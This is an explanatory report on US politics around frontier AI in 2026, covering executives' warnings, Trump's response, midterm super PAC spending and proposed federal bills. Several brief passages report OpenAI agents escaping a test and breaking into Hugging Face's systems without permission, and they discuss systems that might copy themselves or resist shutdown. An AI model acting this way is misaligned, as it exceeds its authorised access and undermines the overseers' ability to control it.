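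He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Coordinating the pace is much harder for one company to commit to, because a developer that slows down loses customers to one that doesn't, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree privately to hold back products. International cooperation depends on China.

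Altman agreed within a day or so and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". He also asked the government to help with international coordination. Musk, who competes with both men and had signed the 2023 pause letter, posted "Dario is right".

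On 15 September Sanders and Bannon appeared together in Washington to demand that humans keep control of AI. Both wanted far more than Amodei did. The week before, Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Salon reported, citing Politico, that OpenAI's chief lobbyist was meanwhile visiting members of both parties to discuss their worries about AI.

### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of social media posts. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail the technology needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused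 Democrats of stoking it.

Most Americans opposed data centres, according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, and the centres had become a major issue in the midterm elections, then seven weeks away. Trump had made building them central to his economic plans. By calling opposition to data centres and fear of extinction parts of the same conspiracy, he could dismiss local complaints about electricity as hysteria.

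Trump was less absolute in conversation. That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed at a technology conference in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that the robots would not be taking over, then said that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, without stopping an industry. This fairly describes his June order. In his posts he also took credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Trump evidently believed that some AI models were dangerous enough for the government to restrict, but he denied that AI could take over by itself, or that this called for rules binding on future presidents.

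Trump's allies questioned the motives of the people issuing warnings. Vance had argued since 2024 that safety rules might protect the large companies that ask for them. Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election and to growing competition from open-source models. The investor Brad Gerstner complained of politically motivated "hyperbolic scare tactics", and Huang thought the risks were overblown. *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* (Kobie, 2026) lists other suspicions, including that Anthropic wanted to attract investors before its shares went on sale and that AI companies hoped to regulate themselves.

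The strongest version of this argument is that if every developer slowed down together, Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their lead, and the cheaper open models that had been gaining on them would lose their chance to catch up. Anthropic had a lot to lose, having just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion.

Trump's own objection weakens this argument. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict rules would ruin Amodei's company, he can hardly be asking for them to make himself rich. Share prices slipped that Monday as investors considered a slower build-out of AI, which also suggests that they did not think the warnings were good for business. The sceptics had interests too, since Huang sells the chips that a faster race requires and Gerstner invests in technology companies. Motives matter less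 here than they did in 2023, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were to blame.

### The accord, the dialogue with China and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On Sunday, the day before Trump's posts, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, suggested that executives and Trump "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out". On Monday, Johnson said the executives would soon meet at the White House.

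On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to deal with the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The external auditor resembles the first of Amodei's steps, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to take. The accord does not commit the companies to slowing down, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Huang's Nvidia and Amodei's Anthropic could both sign because the terms do not require anyone to accept that the danger is real.

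The dialogue with China came first, on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Ramkumar and colleagues had reported in May, before the September warnings, that the two governments were considering official talks about AI risks. A channel for incidents could stop one government from mistaking runaway agents for an attack by the other, which is useful after the Hugging Face incident, but it does not limit what either country may build.

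The day before the posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that warned that AI endangered national security and named Mythos as a threat to Chinese infrastructure. This was at odds with Trump's claim that Xi would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Chen was worried about American hacking, and Vance had also been worried about hacking in April. Because the two governments fear each other's use of AI, they may find it easier to talk about accidents than about limits.

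On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Three weeks after dismissing an AI takeover as a hoax, Trump had put the words "super intelligence" in the names of an accord, a dialogue and an office. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the force suggests that the White House still saw advanced AI mainly as a matter of espionage and cyberattack.

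The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has more legal force than any of these, because the agency can demand documents and sue companies that mislead their customers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to the attack or to the executives.

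### Incidents or famous names

The incidents of these months may have persuaded people. Or politicians and the public may already have been uneasy, and famous executives drew news coverage to that unease.

The timing does not fully fit either explanation. If the attack on Hugging Face had been enough, the strongest reaction should have come in late July, but Hawley acted seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Coxon resigned. The August recess explains some of the delay. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had said after Anthropic's disclosure that hearings would have to wait until Congress returned. Hawley also acted before Amodei published his essay, so the executives cannot have prompted him. Coxon was not well known before he resigned.

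Many of the politicians who responded to the attack already took the risk seriously. Lieu had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and Hawley had sponsored a bill on loss of control in 2025. The attack gave them a real example to describe to colleagues instead of a hypothetical future machine. The clearest changes of mind came in April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, among officials such as Vance and Bessent, who had no record of sympathy for safety advocates. These officials feared hackers, and they changed their minds after private briefings and Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do.

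The executives had more effect on Trump than the attack did. After the attack he said only that he was looking at controls. Within 48 hours of Amodei's essay he spent a day posting in response, and the accord two weeks later was with the executives. But when Altman and Amodei warned of extinction in 2023, they did not ask anyone to slow down. By September 2026 they could cite the attack, and Amodei based half of his argument on it.

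## Campaign money and the midterm elections of November 2026

The AI industry's executives, investors and critics had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections by the time Amodei and Altman asked for AI development to slow down. Investors who wanted light regulation started first, using a strategy copied from the cryptocurrency industry.

### The cryptocurrency model

In 2024 the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the Senate banking committee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the ads focused on whatever was likely to appeal to voters and did not mention the industry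 or its controversies.

The strategy works mainly by threat. After Brown lost, other senators had a reason not to offend the industry, without Fairshake having to spend anything against them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, describes a second tactic, giving fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. That earns loyalty and improves the group's record. Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000.

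Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, said early in 2026 that politicians in both parties were scared this would happen again.

### Leading the Future, Public First and the populists

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to match Fairshake's success, and the two groups shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also contributed. The group wants one national set of AI rules to override state laws. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats; American Mission, which supports Republicans; and Building the Future, which appeared late in the campaign.

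In April 2026 it claimed that the network had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported. By 14 October the main committee had declared receipts of $76 million in its filings, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Some of the difference may be promised money or money that went directly to affiliates.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, which Carson called "the forcing function". Public First consists of a non-profit called Public First Action and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third supports both parties. Public First wants binding safeguards and opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate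 federal ones.

Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and had doubled that by September, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The company barred its gifts from being spent on elections, although Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns.

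The non-profit can also keep its donors secret. Transformer criticised this in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, though it accepted that hidden donations and hidden dangers in a model are different kinds of problem. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then, and other donors had given the rest.

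Both networks are largely the work of people who profit from AI. On the eve of the New York primary, WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* quoted Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, saying that the conflict between the networks mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were planning to go public.

Two populist groups joined later with a different aim. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026, draws on AI company employees and on unions of teachers and professors. It wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic", so that accepting it hurts candidates. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Tomorrow Together relies on Democratic donors. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik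 Ganapathy.

### Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

Bores entered the Democratic primary for retiring Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the primary would almost certainly decide who replaced Nadler. Leading the Future opposed Bores because he had sponsored the RAISE Act.

One early ad claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. Think Big also attacked him over immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, which has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. Mailings urged Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. He also pointed out that Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was paying for the attacks.

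At first the attacks seemed to help Bores. In February he said that being the AI industry's declared enemy had been "nothing but a benefit so far", and just before the vote WUWM reported that the ads had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. Public First bought ads supporting him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million through his own super PAC, You Can Push Back.

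According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using federal filings, counted $21.3 million from the two networks on the race, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries nationwide.

On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could present the result as proof that writing a strict AI law can end a career. White had predicted that the winning side would use the result "as sort of a threat" to other candidates. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A week after the vote, Public First's organisers said the backlash against such attacks was bringing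 in donations.

The vote supports neither side very well. Bores lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and the seat went to another supporter of AI safety. The race was also a weaker warning to politicians than Brown's defeat had been, because in 2024 no rival fund defended the cryptocurrency industry's targets. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill in 2026 could see $8 million of attack ads against Bores, but also $15 million of support.

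The campaign may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating to candidates open to regulation after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. Stan reports that in October even Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

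### The general election

Leading the Future became much more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The network's largest late expenditure was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future supported her in the final weeks. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Published figures for the industry's support of Graham range from $3.2 million, in one count of federal filings, to $4.8 million, in press reports. The network also lost the other two competitive races it entered, in Montana and North Carolina.

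Even so, 41 of the 48 candidates it supported won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is 85%, the same as Fairshake's rate in 2024, but it is weak evidence that the spending persuaded voters, because most of these candidates would have won anyway. In the Texas primaries in March, American Mission also spent over $500,000 on each of two candidates whose races were never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

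Public First took more risks, and ten of its 17 candidates won. Two of the winners had written state AI laws. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in a swing district. Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans, and Larsen's group had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. The law associated with Rutinel dealt with discrimination by automated systems, so both safety advocates and critics focused on AI's present harms can claim his victory. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047.

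The candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed all lost. They included Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, on whose race the cryptocurrency industry had spent $64 million. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a former senator whose earlier defeat had established Fairshake's reputation.

### Why the totals differ

The count in Transformer's *About This Tracker* relies on filings with the Federal Election Commission, including reports of "independent expenditures", money that outside groups spend for or against named candidates. An early copy of the tracker had the groups that favour a light touch ahead, with $8.15 million to $3.56 million. By November the groups that favour regulation had spent far more. Other counts, including those in Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) and the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence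 Operation* (2026), use different definitions.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, cited by Gage | 6 November | Independent expenditures of AI-focused super PACs | $27.9 million for light regulation, $44.4 million for stricter rules |
| White's tracker, cited by Stan | 5 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
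| NDTV Profit | After the election | The two main networks; Public First's figure is its own | At least $54 million by Leading the Future, more than $63 million by Public First |
| Rouhandeh | 30 October | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI groups | More than $29 million |
| Curi | 14 October | Safety groups and individual donors | $48 million |
| Campaign Legal Center | 29 September | Gifts from AI companies and wealthy donors, on both sides, to super PACs and non-profits | More than $180 million |

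The largest figure is for money going into political groups, while most of the others are for money spent on races. These amounts can differ because a group may save its money or pass it on. Leading the Future's main committee sent $47 million to other committees, and adding those transfers to the advertising they paid for would count the same dollars twice. Federal filings also leave out state races, such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

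The November totals for the AI networks are provisional because the final reports on the campaign were not due until 3 December. The networks' donors also spent money on politics in other ways. *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (Hindustan Times, 2026) covered the first of the final reports, which showed that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given another $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

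### What voters said about AI

Polls in 2026 showed that the public was uneasy about AI and wanted more regulation. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In another survey, 65% said the government had done "too little". In a September CNN poll, more than 75% expressed fears or concerns about AI's growth, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

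It is less clear that this decided votes. In the NBC poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But in an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, less than 1% named them the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which favours light regulation. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, noted that they came 19th among the issues in a Times/Siena survey (The Blaze, 2026). Gallup ranked them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

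These results can all be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can choose only one as the most important. Someone who votes on the cost of living may also be angry about a data centre that raises electricity bills. But the 56% is less impressive when compared with the results for other issues. Cato points out that AI ranked last among the issues in several of NBC's state polls, behind the cost of living and corruption. In Ohio, where about half of the year's local votes on data centres took place, the share was 55%, so living near those disputes does not seem to have made AI a much bigger factor.

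The polls also combine AI and data centres in one question, and people can oppose a data centre without having any opinion about superintelligence. In a Gallup poll quoted by the Campaign Legal Center, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, none of which concerned testing frontier models. Cato cautions that the measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval, and it considers such choices properly local, even when communities turn data centres away.

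Candidates who attacked the industry mostly talked about more immediate concerns than extinction. Andrews promised to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. Several Pennsylvania Democrats campaigned against data centres. The clearest reference to extinction came in the victory speech of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who said that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction". He used the warning to attack the people who gave it, which is closer to the populists' argument than to Bostrom's.

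The super PACs' advertising makes the result even harder to interpret. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that committees from both camps used names that gave no hint of their interest in AI and ran ads that did not mention it. A voter persuaded by such an ad has expressed a view on living costs or immigration, so the candidate's win is poor evidence that the public supports the donor's position on AI.

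### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats gained at least 45 seats in the House and nine in the Senate, in a year when voters were angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran. Republican money failed almost everywhere, whether or not it concerned AI. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) measures the share of each group's spending that supported winning candidates, using filings up to 13 November. The share was 3% for the main Republican super PAC in Senate races, 2% for the conservative group Americans for Prosperity Action, and 100% for a leading Democratic committee in Senate races. Leading the Future backed Republicans in all three of its defeats in competitive seats, so those defeats are about what one would expect.

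Public First looked for candidates in both parties who would support safeguards, so its results are a rough test of whether concern about AI decided these races. Gage found that its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. If concern about AI had been decisive, those Republicans should have done better. The most telling race was in Florida, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won re-election against Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Leading the Future, which favors light-touch regulation, had spent over $300,000 supporting Moskowitz in the primaries.

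The wave cannot explain the defeat of Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, a Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance also opposed. Some Democrats had complained that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. In South Carolina, Andrews made data centres a central part of her campaign, and the industry's late support for Graham may have made that easier. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups spent very little.

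Light-touch advocates therefore have good reason to deny that the election was a referendum on AI. Kovacevich added that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support banning data centres did better than those who did, though he has an interest in saying so. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reported that winners in Ohio, Georgia, Wisconsin, Maine and Michigan had all supported a moratorium in some form. Kovacevich's argument can still be true, because candidates can win with an unpopular policy in a good year for their party. But the local votes suggest that restricting data centres was not unpopular.

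The effect on politicians may be larger than the effect on voters. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this subject more than the industry's money. Fairshake succeeded because politicians believed it had ended Brown's career, whether or not it had. If they now believe AI money hurts a campaign, that belief can influence them too, even if the economy and Iran decided the election.

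Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it would continue to 2028. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". This is the network's best remaining argument, since a minority of senators can block a bill. But the politicians it supported may not be reliable allies. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom it had helped elect governor of Florida, endorsed state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose.

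## The bills before Congress in late 2026

Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models by the midterm elections, though members had proposed measures ranging from safety disclosures to a ban on superintelligence. Most sponsors wanted developers to tell the government more, but they disagreed about who should be able to stop a model and whether states could keep stricter rules.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the forerunner of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Developers would have to give the department information about an advanced system before deploying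 it. Because this duty begins at deployment, it would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six original sponsors, three from each party.

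The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Larger developers have more duties, and each tier adds to the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Size test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | None beyond the compute threshold | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
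| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company has to meet both size tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that spent billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence but sold nothing would stay there. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

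The bill counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 usually requires a death or injury. The bill does not define "loss of control", but it would probably have required OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped from their test.

The annual audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The verifier's job is harder, because it has to judge whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 has no such test. The FRONTIER Act's standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. In the simplest form, a model passes if

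benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm.

Suppose a model promises benefits of $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Extinction is much harder to fit into this formula. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when they weigh safety rules. On that basis, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people has an expected cost of

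10^-6 × 8.2 × 10^9 × $1.3 × 10^7 ≈ $107 billion,

and the model fails. Nobody can measure the probability that finely, and AI researchers' estimates differ by far more than a factor of a million if one counts those who think the risk is negligible. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

The company also chooses and pays its verifier. To discourage leniency, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and requires the under secretary to revoke the licence of any verifier that approves inadequate safeguards. But nobody could sue a verifier over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The June draft would have required all large developers to use verifiers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes large developers as those with annual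 revenue above $500 million. The July bill requires only the very largest developers to use verifiers, starting a year after the under secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client.

### An order to stop

If a frontier model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. Courts could review the order in that period only on constitutional grounds.

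A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after re-examining the facts. A developer that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the model's output, which would stop a company from evading the order by retraining.

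This section would also restrain the government by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, officials used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Under this section, a company in that position could demand reasons and a hearing, though officials might avoid the procedure by citing some other danger.

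The power would be useful only if somebody recognised the danger in time and the secretary was willing to act. A verifier that found an imminent risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would not have to issue an order. In 2026 the decision would have been Howard Lutnick's, and he had complained that people used national security as a pretext for regulating AI. A secretary with different views might act too quickly, and a company could lose 45 days to a rival before a judge heard its case.

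The Leadership Now Project, a business group, called for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, along with compulsory incident reports and liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### One state rule under three versions

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI development. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First, called this provision a "generational mistake", and one of his groups bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop it. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the bar on state laws. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the bar. Industry and labour groups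 opposed the draft too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

In July the sponsors narrowed the bill's proposed ban on state laws to those governing developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. But they also removed the three-year limit, making the proposed ban permanent. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the ban's targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a third version, which would set a federal minimum standard and override only weaker state laws.

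If Utah required developers to report every critical safety incident within 24 hours, its rule would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which sets that deadline only for incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Version | State rules that give way | Utah's 24-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 4 June | Rules on AI development, for three years | Probably unenforceable until the three years are over |
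| Bill of 23 July | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no time limit | Unenforceable |
| Outline of 19 November | Rules less protective than the federal one | Enforceable |

Utah's HB 286 would have given developers 15 days to report incidents. Under Trahan's outline, the federal 72-hour deadline would replace that one. The outcome is harder to predict for a state law that required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents in which someone was hurt, because its deadline would be shorter than the federal one but it would cover fewer incidents. Judges would probably have to decide whether such a law was "more protective".

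Read literally, the July version would override a state's reporting deadline but not a state ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, like the one in the original RAISE Act, because such a ban is not a duty to disclose, submit to an audit or report an incident. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, which matters because the July bill has no employee protection of its own. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did.

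The bill's bar on state laws would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. California could therefore lose part of SB 53 months before anything replaced it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted this gap closed.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a single national standard. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, its president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wanted Congress to define what an AI audit would measure before requiring one. He also argued that differing state rules cost small businesses the most, though the frontier laws apply to few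 of them. Under a federal floor, large developers would still have to follow the strictest state on each subject, which is much of what the association wants to avoid.

Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, most companies could comply everywhere by following the federal law, at least until a state passed something stricter.

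Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, was less consistent. He said Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, and it would override much of HB 286. He also objected to a three-year bar on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI", although the bar in the House bill no longer had an end date.

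Trahan's outline also covers recursive self-improvement. Developers would face disclosure and audit requirements when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A compute threshold is a poor guide to whether a model can do this work, since a model of modest size might still be good at designing its successor.

### A kill switch, a ban and prison terms

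Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

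The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, so a system in its first year on the market might not be covered. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it because of the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have applied to that attack.

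A shutdown requirement is a sensible response to a system that misbehaves on its developer's computers. It would help less with a system that had copied itself elsewhere or that prevented people from switching it off. Safety advocates who expect such behaviour want to stop anyone from building the most capable systems.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence: speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down.

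These tests are easier to apply than the word's usual meaning, "far beyond human ability". But AI models already help with AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission. If any one of the abilities were enough, the ban would cover models that companies already have. If the ban applied only to models with all of them, a developer could keep a very capable system legal by making sure it obeyed a shutdown command, which might be a good result.

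Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the ban, was also planning a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, and treat the release of a model that destroys civilian populations as a crime against humanity. The threat of prison may deter engineers more than a fine on their employer would. But safety testers disable safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the bill would need an exception for them.

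In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia proposed mandatory government tests of the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy wanted to let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, which would encourage caution without requiring officials to judge a model in advance. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Ted Cruz blocked a Senate bill to create an AI safety board.

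### What divided government allows

The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they do not take control until January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China were more likely to pass, because House leaders of both parties wanted to add them to the annual defence bill.

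In the new Congress, a bill with every Democratic vote would still need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto with all members voting, it would need

290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House and 67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate.

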